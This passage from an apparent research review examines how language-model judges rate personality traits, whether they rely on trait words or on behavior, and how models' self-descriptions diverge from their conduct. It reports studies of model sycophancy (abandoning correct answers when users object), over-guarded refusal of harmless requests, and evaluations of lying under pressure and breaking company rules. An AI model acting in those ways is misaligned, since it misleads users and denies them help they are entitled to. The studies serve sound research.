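Even perfect agreement would not show what the judge had relied on. Suppose that the trait words and the behavior suggest the same rating in 90 of 100 texts and conflict in the other 10. A judge that only counts trait words will agree with a person who looks only at behavior on 90% of the texts. A researcher might reasonably call this excellent agreement, but the judge would be wrong about all 10 texts where the words and the behavior conflict.

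The person may also be counting trait words. Molchanova and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words that made them think a writer had a trait. In texts written to express high conscientiousness, the most common highlighted nouns included "responsibility", "organization" and "reliability", and the most common adjectives included "responsible", "structured" and "reliable". Verbs such as "plan" and "prioritize" also appeared, but the researchers found that nouns and adjectives distinguished the levels of a trait better than verbs. Because the researchers asked for words and phrases, the annotators couldn't easily mark something like the order of steps in a plan. Still, trait vocabulary clearly influenced people as well.

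Most of these studies gave people and judges the same description of the trait. Molchanova and colleagues used identical instructions for both, the experts in Feng and colleagues' study used the judge's scoring guide, and Geng and colleagues showed annotators the two pole words from the judge's prompt. This makes the comparison fair, because everyone is rating the same thing. It also means that people given the definition can look for its words in the text, as the judge might.

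Courtis and Hu counted a trial as a success if the rater picked the steered post in more than 80% of the trial's 20 pairs. Their results suggest that judges sometimes respond to differences that people don't notice.

| Trait | Successful trials, chat models | Successful trials, people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
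| Openness | 50% | 30% |

People did slightly better than the chat models on the two easiest traits and clearly worse on agreeableness and openness. The chat models may have read more carefully, or steering may have added a few words from the trait description that people skimmed over, and the percentages fit both explanations.

### Keeping the trait name out of the situation

Some researchers have a good answer to the worry about matching words, because they carefully keep trait names out of places where they could influence the result. Geng and colleagues left the pole names out of Gemini's situations. They also required that people at the two poles respond differently because they care about different things, that the situation not seem to be about the trait, and that neither response look more ethical, competent or normal than the other. GPT-4.1-mini checked each situation, and Gemini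 rewrote those that failed, for up to three rounds.

These rules make it harder to get a high score by boasting. Each situation ends with a question about what the character does, so a good answer has to describe an action. The annotators also didn't know which pole Qwen had been told to express, so they couldn't just confirm what the researchers hoped to find.

However, the rules apply only to the situation, and Qwen's instructions still contained the pole word, as in "known for being cunning". Qwen could repeat the word in its answer, and both the annotators and the judge were given the word. The answer is also only a character's account of what he would do, which is better evidence than "I am cunning" but is not observed behavior.

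Geng and colleagues' comparison of prompts is a stronger reply. When they gave Qwen only the character's name, without the trait, 310 of 402 scales produced enough clear responses at both poles to pass the judge's filter. The judge can therefore recognize a trait even when the writing model's instructions don't name it. Adding the trait word raised the number to 385. Part of this increase came from harmful poles, which Qwen acted out more readily when the prompt named the harmful trait as well as the villain. The rest may be due to clearer behavior or to answers that repeated the trait word.

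Moskvoretskii and colleagues removed the trait from the instructions when they tested their persona vectors. They had the model continue a neutral sentence, such as one about Alex advising somebody on how to get ahead at work, while they added a trait's vector to its activations. As controls, they used random vectors of the same size and vectors calculated after shuffling the labels that marked which texts showed the trait. The real vectors raised the judge's scores 3 to 10 times as much as the controls, so the judge was responding to something specific to the trait and not just to strange text. But a vector derived from texts about malice can make a model use malicious-sounding words as well as give malicious advice, and either could have raised the score.

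## Which words a judge's score depends on

Masking the malicious words would show whether a judge's score depended on them. Some words are good evidence of a trait, so a drop in the score wouldn't by itself show that the judge was wrong. The judge is wrong if a word affects its score more than the word's connection with the trait justifies, so the researcher also has to know how well the word predicts the trait.

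### Cue validity and cue use

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to language models. Nobody can observe conscientiousness directly, but it affects things that people can observe, such as labels on boxes or the word "organized" in a diary. Brunswik called these things cues. His model combines cue validity, which is how well a cue predicts the trait, with cue use, which is how strongly a judge's score depends on the cue.

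A judge over-rewards a cue if its use of the cue exceeds the cue's validity. In an invented example, people whose diaries contain the word "organized" average 3.6 on a five-point conscientiousness questionnaire and everyone else averages 3.3, so the word's validity is 0.3 points. If deleting the word lowers the judge's score by 0.8 points on average, the judge over-rewards it by 0.5 points. This calculation assumes that the diaries are otherwise alike. People who call themselves organized may also describe more careful plans, which would account for part of the 0.3-point difference.

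Both figures need to be in points on the same scale because correlations could mislead. A judge whose only evidence was this word could correctly give 3.6 to everyone who used it and 3.3 to everyone else, and its scores would correlate with the word at 1.

The validity of a cue also depends on what the researcher treats as the truth about a person. Someone who writes "I'm so disorganized" will probably say the same on a questionnaire, even if her desk is tidy. Nearly all the studies below compare judges' scores with questionnaire scores, which favors judges that rely on trait words.

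### Cues that a model represents but does not use

A model can also fail to use a valid cue. Laubrock therefore divides the lens in two. The first lens turns the cues in a text into activations, and the second turns the activations into an answer. Laubrock's main test was about authorship, not personality. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from people or an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

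Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and they separated the two kinds of text well. So did classifiers that only counted short sequences of words. The models' own answers did not separate the texts well and often ranked them in the wrong order.

A pilot study with four commercial models shows two ways a judge's answers can go wrong. The models judged whether short chat messages were written by a human or an AI, and the AI messages came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the four labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human message in 69% to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt. It ranked the messages fairly well, but its threshold for answering "AI" was too high. GPT-5.4-mini ranked the AI message higher in only 20% to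 34% of cases, which is worse than guessing, so its ranking was wrong as well.

Training can change how a model uses what it represents. Post-training worsened the six models' answers about authorship on average, but it improved several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed for chat messages.

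This doesn't show that judges misuse cues to personality, but a model that represents traits, as Qwen does in Geng and colleagues' study, could have the same gap.

### Masking most of the content words

In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested how well models judge the Big Five from text with most content words removed. They used three kinds of text whose writers had also completed personality questionnaires.

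| Texts | Number | Average words | Average words left after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in which students wrote whatever came to mind | 2,468 | 672 | 471 |
| Introductions that students posted on a course forum | 226 | 89 | 54 |
| Single Facebook statuses | 164 | 17 | 10 |

The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had to label the writer "high" or "low" on all five traits. All five models judged the introductions, the unmasked statuses and a sample of 226 essays, but only GPT-5.4-mini judged the full set of essays.

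Harbison and Goel replaced every word with an underscore except function words, such as "the", "I", "not" and "very", and words from published lists of emotional and thinking-related vocabulary. They also kept punctuation and emoji. In one essay, "as stress-free as possible and as happy as possible" became "_ stress-_ as _ and _ happy as _".

They measured success in two ways. Rank correlation measures whether the writers whom the judge labels "high" tend to be those with high questionnaire scores. Cohen's kappa measures how often the judge's label is right, with a correction for chance:

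kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because 84% of the students who wrote introductions had high conscientiousness scores. A judge that always answered "high" would be right 84% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 84%, so its kappa would be zero.

| Texts and judge | Trait | Rank correlation, full → masked | Kappa, full → masked |
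|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-5.4-mini | Conscientiousness | 0.220 → 0.121 | 0.220 → 0.119 |
| | Extraversion | 0.187 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.144 |
| | Openness | 0.168 → 0.158 | 0.124 → 0.145 |
| | Agreeableness | 0.151 → 0.150 | 0.135 → 0.136 |
| | Neuroticism | 0.115 → 0.083 | 0.044 → 0.026 |
| Introductions, GPT-4o-mini | Extraversion | 0.226 → 0.062 | 0.173 → 0.058 |
| Statuses, GPT-4o | Conscientiousness | 0.163 → 0.088 | 0.148 → 0.044 |
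| | Neuroticism | 0.184 → −0.058 | 0.183 → −0.056 |

All these figures are low. About half of the essay writers were high on conscientiousness, so a kappa of 0.220 means GPT-5.4-mini was right about 61% of the time. Masking reduced this to about 56%. With so many essays, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Masking hardly changed accuracy on agreeableness.

For neuroticism, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation (0.115) is higher than its kappa (0.044) because its threshold was poorly placed. Together, the two values imply that it gave about 96% of the essay writers the same label. The model had some information about who was more neurotic, but its labels reflected little of it.

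In the introductions, the correlation for extraversion was statistically detectable in seven of the ten combinations of model and prompt before masking and in only two after. All ten tests used the same 226 posts, so they aren't independent, but the drop is not limited to GPT-4o-mini. The forum's template asked students about their hobbies, so the posts contained many words such as "sports" and "friends", most of which the mask would remove.

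The Facebook results are too weak to interpret. Of 50 correlations from the unmasked statuses, four were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

### Why this is not a clean test of trait vocabulary

The fall for conscientiousness does not by itself show that the judge relied on trait words, because the mask also removed topics and actions. Under the same rule, "The boxes are in the hall with a room name on each" from the second moving plan would become something like "The _ are in the _ with a _ on each", and the judge would lose the evidence of organized behavior. "I am extremely organized" would keep its first three words and might keep "organized", depending on the word lists.

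Those lists also leave many trait words unmasked. The groups that Harbison and Goel kept include nervousness, timidity, warmth and order. "Nervous" is an ordinary word for someone high in neuroticism, and "timid" for someone low in extraversion. A judge that relied entirely on such words could do about as well on the masked essays as on the originals. This may partly explain why neuroticism and agreeableness fell so little.

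A third difficulty is that the table reports agreement with questionnaires, not how far each score moved. If a judge gives a word too much weight, masking that word should bring scores closer to the truth, so agreement might rise. Agreement for agreeableness could have stayed near 0.15 because the masked words didn't affect the scores, or because some had made the scores more accurate and others less, and the effects of losing them canceled out. Harbison and Goel also compared the masked texts only with the originals, so part of the fall in agreement may come from the many underscores in the masked texts rather than from the loss of the words.

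### The reasons judges give

Harbison and Goel also tested whether a prompt can steer a judge away from topics. GPT-4o-mini labeled the 226 student introductions for extraversion and explained each label. One prompt asked for evidence from the text, and another told the model to use only writing style, word choice and language patterns. The share of explanations that the researchers coded as linguistic rose from 50.0% with the first prompt to 67.7% with the second, but 31.9% still mentioned topics or demographic details, down from 50.0%.

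One person did all the coding, and the categories are not easy to apply. For example, one explanation was that a post lacked "social or outgoing language" and focused on academic interests. The coder counted this explanation as linguistic, although academic interests are a topic.

The explanations also didn't help distinguish right labels from wrong ones. With the first prompt, sports and fitness came up in 14 explanations for correct "high" labels and in 14 for incorrect ones. If GPT-4o-mini did rely on sports, the cue was of little use in these posts. But the required output format put the label before the explanation, so the model may have produced a plausible reason for a label it had reached in some other way.

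### Removing the passages that a model considers relevant

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used the judge model itself to select which passages to remove. They asked the model which signs in a text would indicate a trait, then had it mark every passage that matched its list. They deleted those passages and asked for a new label. They tested five models this way, on the same essay collection that Harbison and Goel used.

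GPT-4o was right 57% of the time on average, both with the marked passages and without them. Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that whether relevant text is present makes little difference to a model's evaluations. But in their detailed results, GPT-4o's labels changed a great deal. The table below, calculated from those results, gives the share of writers GPT-4o labeled "high" before and after the deletion.

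| Trait | Writers with high questionnaire scores | Writers with low questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 89% → 46% | 80% → 25% |
| Conscientiousness | 71% → 15% | 51% → 7% |
| Extraversion | 67% → 30% | 50% → 18% |
| Agreeableness | 75% → 50% | 59% → 35% |
| Neuroticism | 94% → 83% | 88% → 69% |

The marked passages had made GPT-4o more likely to label writers conscientious, whether they were high or low in conscientiousness. Without them, it called hardly anyone conscientious. It became much worse at identifying conscientious writers and much better at identifying the others, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

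This is good evidence that GPT-4o relied heavily on cues that had little validity. For openness, it labeled 89% of the open writers and 80% of the others "high" when given the full essays, a difference of 9 percentage points. Without the passages it considered relevant, the difference was 21 points, so those passages had made its labels less informative. For neuroticism the difference also grew, from 6 points to 14, while for conscientiousness it shrank from 20 to 8.

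Some of the shift toward "low" is reasonable, since a judge that must choose between two labels and finds no sign of a trait should probably choose "low". The other models behaved differently from GPT-4o. Mistral, for example, labeled more writers conscientious after the passages it had marked were removed, so GPT-4o's heavy use of such passages is not a general property of language models. Small changes such as rewording the prompt also altered 20 to 40% of decisions.

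The deleted passages contained both trait words and behavior, so this experiment can't separate the two either. Some of the errors suggest that ChatGPT marked passages just for being about the right subject. For the criterion "lack of empathy", a sign of psychopathy, it marked a passage whose writer "felt deeply" for a grieving father, even though it wrote in its explanation that she showed empathy. Yanitski and Westbury found the same confusion of topic and pole in embeddings.

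### When the text contains the answer

Classifiers trained to recognize Myers–Briggs types show most clearly how a score can depend on particular words. The Myers–Briggs indicator is a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types with names like "INTJ", though it has little support among personality psychologists. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each letter of a writer's type. They used 50 posts from each of 8,600 people on a personality forum.

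Forum members often mention their types, so Saeteros and colleagues retrained BERT on posts with every type name masked, only 1.6% of the words. They also made a third version with the same share of words masked at random. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC). For the first row, this is the chance that the classifier ranks a random introvert as more introverted than a random extravert, so guessing would score 0.5.

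| Letter pair | Original posts | Type names masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 |
| Intuition or sensing | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 |
| Feeling or thinking | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 |

For introversion, masking the type names removed about 60% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Masking random words, a control that Harbison and Goel's experiment lacked, removed almost none of it, so damage to the text does not explain the drop.

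The masked posts may still have contained hints. The mask symbol was more common in extraverts' posts, and other personality jargon remained. Performance on "feeling or thinking" fell the least, perhaps because people can refer to it without using a type name. After masking, "feel" and "feeling" were among the words most typical of "feeling" writers.

The researchers told Dolan (2025), in *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds*, that the classifiers were "essentially 'cheating'". The correct answers were the types that forum members had given for themselves, so "INTJ" was an excellent cue on that forum and BERT's use of it was not over-reward. The cue would be useless for judging a moving plan written by someone who has never heard of Myers–Briggs. A prompted judge hasn't learned from this forum's correct answers, so it need not depend on type names in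 the same way.

Saeteros and colleagues also trained classifiers for the Big Five on the student essays, and these were right between 59% and 64% of the time. To see which words mattered, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank input into the real text and adds up how much each word moves the prediction. For conscientiousness, the important words included "work", "homework", "assignment" and "classes". These words name topics rather than traits, and Harbison and Goel's mask would probably have removed most of them. That could explain the fall in conscientiousness without involving trait vocabulary.

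The effect of a word also depended on its context. "Hate" was among the most important words for agreeableness, partly because of sentences like "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me". In a simple word count, "hate" would have counted as a sign of hostility.

However, the researchers calculated these word scores only for texts that the classifier had labeled correctly. A word that often misled the classifier would do so mostly in the texts they left out. One of the essays that best represented high conscientiousness for the classifier praises to-do lists and adds "I feel so organized when I make them", which both names the trait and reports the habit. We would learn more about over-reward from an essay by someone who feels organized but is not.

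### Adding trait words to the prompt

If judges know too little about a trait, a fuller description should help. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, compared a short prompt with an enriched one that added a description of the trait, questionnaire-style statements and lists of Goldberg's adjectives. The judges had to answer 1 if the trait was present and 0 if it was absent. Four small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, received both prompts, and GPT-4 received only the short one.

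The enriched prompt made the models answer "present" more often. They correctly identified more of the people who had the trait but also wrongly included more of those who didn't, and gains in accuracy were small and inconsistent. In the terms of Laubrock's pilot study, the extra words mainly lowered the threshold for answering "present" and did little to improve the ranking. This occasionally helped a model that had answered "present" too rarely, as with Mistral's judgments of agreeableness from Facebook posts, which became the most balanced result in the enriched-prompt study.

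A judge that matched words in the text with words in the prompt would behave like this, since a longer list offers more chances for a match. But the prompt listed adjectives for both answers and gave questionnaire-style statements only for "present", so a model that followed it sensibly could have ended up with the same bias. Telling these explanations apart would require a prompt that describes both answers equally.

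Larger models may not gain much either. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025) also tested prompts with added descriptions from personality theory. Di Cursi and colleagues report that ChatGPT 4's best correlations with questionnaire scores were between 0.25 and 0.29.

### Interviews that contain more than the judge uses

Essays and forum posts may contain too little about their writers. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used interviews with 518 adults about their daily lives and stressful experiences. GPT-4.1 mini's scores correlated with the interviewees' own questionnaire scores at 0.250 for conscientiousness, 0.132 for agreeableness and less than 0.07 for the other three traits. Asking the model to reason before scoring made almost no difference. The researchers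 also trained smaller models on some of the interviews and tested them on the rest, but every correlation in the study was below 0.26.

In a follow-up on the same interviews, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 mini, whose scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at no more than 0.158. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews with their questionnaire scores and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its correlations were 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness. The transcripts evidently contained cues that predicted the questionnaire scores, and the prompted model didn't use them well. Laubrock found the same pattern for authorship.

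The trained model may have learned something other than personality. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions differed between groups. A model could identify a firefighter from talk of fires and predict the average score for firefighters. If the groups differed in conscientiousness, its predictions would correlate well with the scores across the whole sample, even if it couldn't tell which firefighters were more conscientious than others.

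The two studies also got very different results for conscientiousness, even though both used the same OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, and the same type of regression. The correlation was 0.070 in the first study and 0.476 in the second. Each test set contained only about 100 people, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance alone. The figure of 0.718 needs to be replicated on new interviews before anyone relies on it.

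Other studies also find that prompted models do worse than trained ones. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement with self-reports was lowest for models with no task-specific training and rose as models were adapted more closely to the task. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025) gave GPT-4o a prompt that listed parts of each trait, such as order and self-discipline, and Harbison and Goel note that classifiers trained on embeddings did better than GPT-4o.

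### The strongest contrary evidence

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got much better results from prompted models. Seven commercial models scored the Big Five from people's spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at levels similar to or higher than established benchmarks, such as the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them. That agreement was a respectable 0.47 for conscientiousness in John and colleagues' community sample.

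The comparison with friends and relatives is indirect. The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, says that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family did, but later says that the study didn't test this. Wright and colleagues compared the models with benchmarks, so we don't know how friends of the just over 160 participants would have done.

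Another study did compare a model and informants on the same people. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Derner and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Czechs to write four letters of about 200 words each. Both their partners and outside raters judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4, which too often answered "high". The partners knew far more about the writers than four letters reveal, but the outside raters were strangers. GPT-4 is older than some of the other models in this section, so the result may not hold for its successors.

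Differences in the kind of text can explain only part of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues suggest that free narratives may reveal more than answers to an interviewer's questions. But the student essays were also streams of thought, and GPT-5.4-mini's best correlation on them was 0.220. What people write about probably does matter. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people chatted with GPT-4, which then estimated their traits. Correlations averaged about 0.45 when the chatbot's role was to assess the user's personality, and were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant. People answering questions about their personality presumably use more trait words and describe more of their habits than people who want help with an email.

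The amount of writing matters when there is very little of it. Harbison and Goel's Facebook test used one status of about 17 words per person, while *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024) used 200 statuses, or roughly 3,400 words. Zhu and colleagues describe the correlations in the 200-status study as moderate. But more words alone aren't enough, since GPT-5 mini did badly on the interviews even though they averaged 2,955 words.

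The form of the questionnaire scores matters too. Harbison and Goel had only "high" and "low" labels for the essays, which discards the difference between a slightly and an extremely conscientious writer. If two scores follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, splitting both at the middle reduces their correlation to

(2/π) × arcsin(*r*)

A correlation of 0.22 between labels therefore corresponds to about 0.34 between full scores, which is closer to Wright and colleagues' benchmarks. The same correction doesn't apply to the interview results, because those studies already used full scores. Their questionnaire had only ten items, two for each trait, and was not very reliable. Correcting for the low reliability would raise GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.158 to about 0.19.

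The scoring method may explain more. According to the University of Michigan, the models answered personality questions as they predicted each person would. Harbison and Goel asked for one label per trait, and Zhu and colleagues asked for one number. Averaging over several questions reduces random error, and Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging over models as well. The most direct test would be to try the same procedure on the interviews, which nobody seems to have done.

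Wright and colleagues' results show that some prompted judges use valid cues well enough to be useful. They don't show whether those cues are trait words or descriptions of behavior, since a diary can contain both. The models' scores also predicted people's daily behavior and mental health, which makes it less likely that the models had merely picked up how people like to describe themselves. But people who call themselves disorganized may well be less organized in daily life, so a judge that relied only on trait words could also predict these outcomes to some extent.

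## When a model's self-description and its conduct differ

If models always behaved as they described themselves, a judge that relied on trait words would seldom misjudge them, and it would hardly matter whether the words or the behavior had raised a model's score.

The weaker the match, the worse such a judge does. Suppose its scores depend only on how organized a model claims to be, plus some random error. For straight-line relationships, the correlation between the scores and the model's conduct is then

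*r*(score, conduct) = *r*(score, claim) × *r*(claim, conduct)

A judge that reads every claim correctly can match the correlation between claims and conduct, whether that is 0.9 or 0.1, but can't exceed it.

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to measure what models claim about themselves. The results show how much weight a model's account of itself deserves as evidence, but not how often judges err, because a judge of ordinary replies doesn't see the questionnaires.

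### Questionnaire answers and behavior in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The models ranged from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then adapted psychology tasks in which studies of people suggest how each trait should affect behavior.

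For risk-taking, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. For implicit bias, it matched words for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then received the same dilemma from a user with the opposite opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence, first when answering and again on review. The researchers compared its first confidence rating with its accuracy and with its second rating.

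Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, against 50% expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases, GPT-4o in 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, but only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

These percentages measure whether models resemble people, which is more than a judge needs. If a model's claims to be agreeable reliably went with less sycophancy, they would be informative but would count here as a failure. The figures for single models compare runs that differed only in random seed, temperature and a default system prompt. GPT-4o may have rated itself slightly more agreeable in one run than in another for no lasting reason, leaving little for the questionnaire to predict.

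A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers created the differences. They wrote instructions in three styles, using trait keywords to tell a model to be agreeable or self-regulated. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received the instruction, with a coefficient of 0 meaning that a score had no predictive value.

| Instruction | Coefficient for the self-report | Coefficient for behavior |
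|---|---|---|
| Be agreeable | Agreeableness: 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Be self-regulated | Self-regulation: 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied. In one comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable instruction by about 52 (*e*^3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (*e*^0.03). At least one style of instruction did have a detectable effect on sycophancy, but none had a detectable effect on risk-taking.

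The instructions and the questionnaire share so much vocabulary that we should expect at least a change in self-reports. The instruction to be self-regulated even had a larger effect on self-reported conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than on self-regulation. The behavior tested was only loosely related to the trait. A kind person can keep her opinion about a moral dilemma when somebody disagrees, so a model that calls itself agreeable and doesn't change its answer hasn't contradicted itself. A task closer to the trait, such as replying to someone who is upset, might have shown a larger effect.

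### Other models as observers

Ordinary conversation gives a model more chances to show the trait it has been told to have. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) used GPT-4o to play 100 characters, each with a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Each character's instructions described each level with three adjectives, so a character low in extraversion might be "timid", "silent" and "unsociable".

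Fifteen other GPT-4o agents played each character's friends, relatives and colleagues. Each agent talked with the character in five situations and then rated it on 50 items from the International Personality Item Pool. The character rated itself on the same items. In a small check, people also read conversations and rated the characters. The table shows how similarly each pair of measures ranked the characters.

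| Measures compared | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and self-report | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Instructions and observers | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| People and self-report | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| People and observers | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The self-reports reproduced the instructions almost perfectly, but people who read the conversations often perceived a different personality. The observers came closer to the human ratings on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while the self-reports were slightly closer on conscientiousness and extraversion. Huang and Hadfi averaged the ratings of all 15 observers, which removes much of the random error, but this can't explain the observers' advantage because self-reports that follow the instructions at 0.93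 or better contain little random error to remove.

One character, Ethan, had the lowest possible level of agreeableness. He rated his own agreeableness 1.7 out of 5, but the observers rated it 3.0 on average. When a colleague asked how to divide a project's resources, Ethan suggested sharing them evenly and added "Sorry if that's not much help." Most readers of the conversation would not call him disagreeable, as a judge that believed his self-report would. Across all characters, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the characters did. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training GPT-4o to please its users caused the difference.

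The people and the observers agreed with each other more than with answers based on the instructions, as one would expect, since both had read the conversations. They may also have relied on the same trait words. Ethan, who was also very low in openness, told his colleague that "trying something new or adventurous isn't usually worth the risk". The advice is cautious, but it also contains "adventurous", one of the plainest words for openness.

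### Twenty-five models, 151 people and three judges

A mismatch between questionnaires and conduct might also arise because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He wrote 300 items and gave each of them 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A factor analysis of 240 items gave five traits:

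- responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and showing enthusiasm
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness, or caution and a readiness to refuse
- boldness, or originality and confidence
- verbosity, which includes disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue

The models' answers were very consistent. When Contreras computed each model's trait scores separately from the first 15 runs and the last 15, the two sets correlated at 0.965 or higher.

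To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the traits without demanding them, such as a request for restaurant recommendations. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, giving 906 ratings in total. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the full set, but each skipped replies from its own developer's models. The people and the model judges used the same five statements, one for each trait. Contreras averaged the scores for each model and correlated the averages across models.

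| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings, even though people and language-model judges agreed fairly well about the same models. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this mismatch. Correcting for it raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves the correlations for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

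The mismatch between self-description and conduct is clearest for guardedness, because people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). A developer who checked a judge against models' self-reports might therefore conclude that both were accurate. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.042, but this is one of five possible tests, and the result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

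Contreras also checked whether a single quality could explain the correlations among the three measures. Suppose this quality correlates with self-reports at *a*, with the judges' scores at *b* and with people's ratings at *c*. The correlations between the measures are then *ab*, *bc* and *ac*. Multiplying the first two gives *ab*²*c*, which can't be larger than *ac* because *b*² is at most 1. Self-reports and people's ratings should therefore correlate at no less than about 0.31 (0.53 × 0.59). The observed correlation is 0.18, but with so few models the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the analysis had ruled out a single quality, but Contreras then found that he had scored some items in the wrong direction, and he now calls the pattern suggestive.

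### What the judges responded to

The judges' verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with the average number of words in a model's replies, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Contreras takes this as an example of language-model judges' known bias toward length. But the human averages rest on far fewer ratings and have a reliability of only 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, the usual correction for such noise, gives about 0.79. The reliability is a rough estimate, but people may have relied on length almost as much as the judges did. Length is also a sensible cue for verbosity, and a better one than the models' descriptions of themselves, which correlated with word count at 0.12.

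Controlling for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings of responsiveness from 0.53 to 0.67, so length doesn't explain the agreement. Contreras suggests that training may give models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

None of this isolates trait vocabulary as the cause. The judges never saw the self-reports, and Contreras didn't change or remove any words in the replies. His questionnaire also mostly avoids trait adjectives and describes habits instead, such as giving more background than the user asked for. A common idea of helpfulness could include stock phrases about being glad to help, but it could just as easily be about which information to give first.

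### Newer models predicting their own behavior

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models for more exact self-descriptions than ratings. In one of their nine evaluations, a user disputes a model's correct answer. The researchers measured how often the model gave up its correct answer in each academic subject and asked it to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. The other evaluations covered behaviors such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules.

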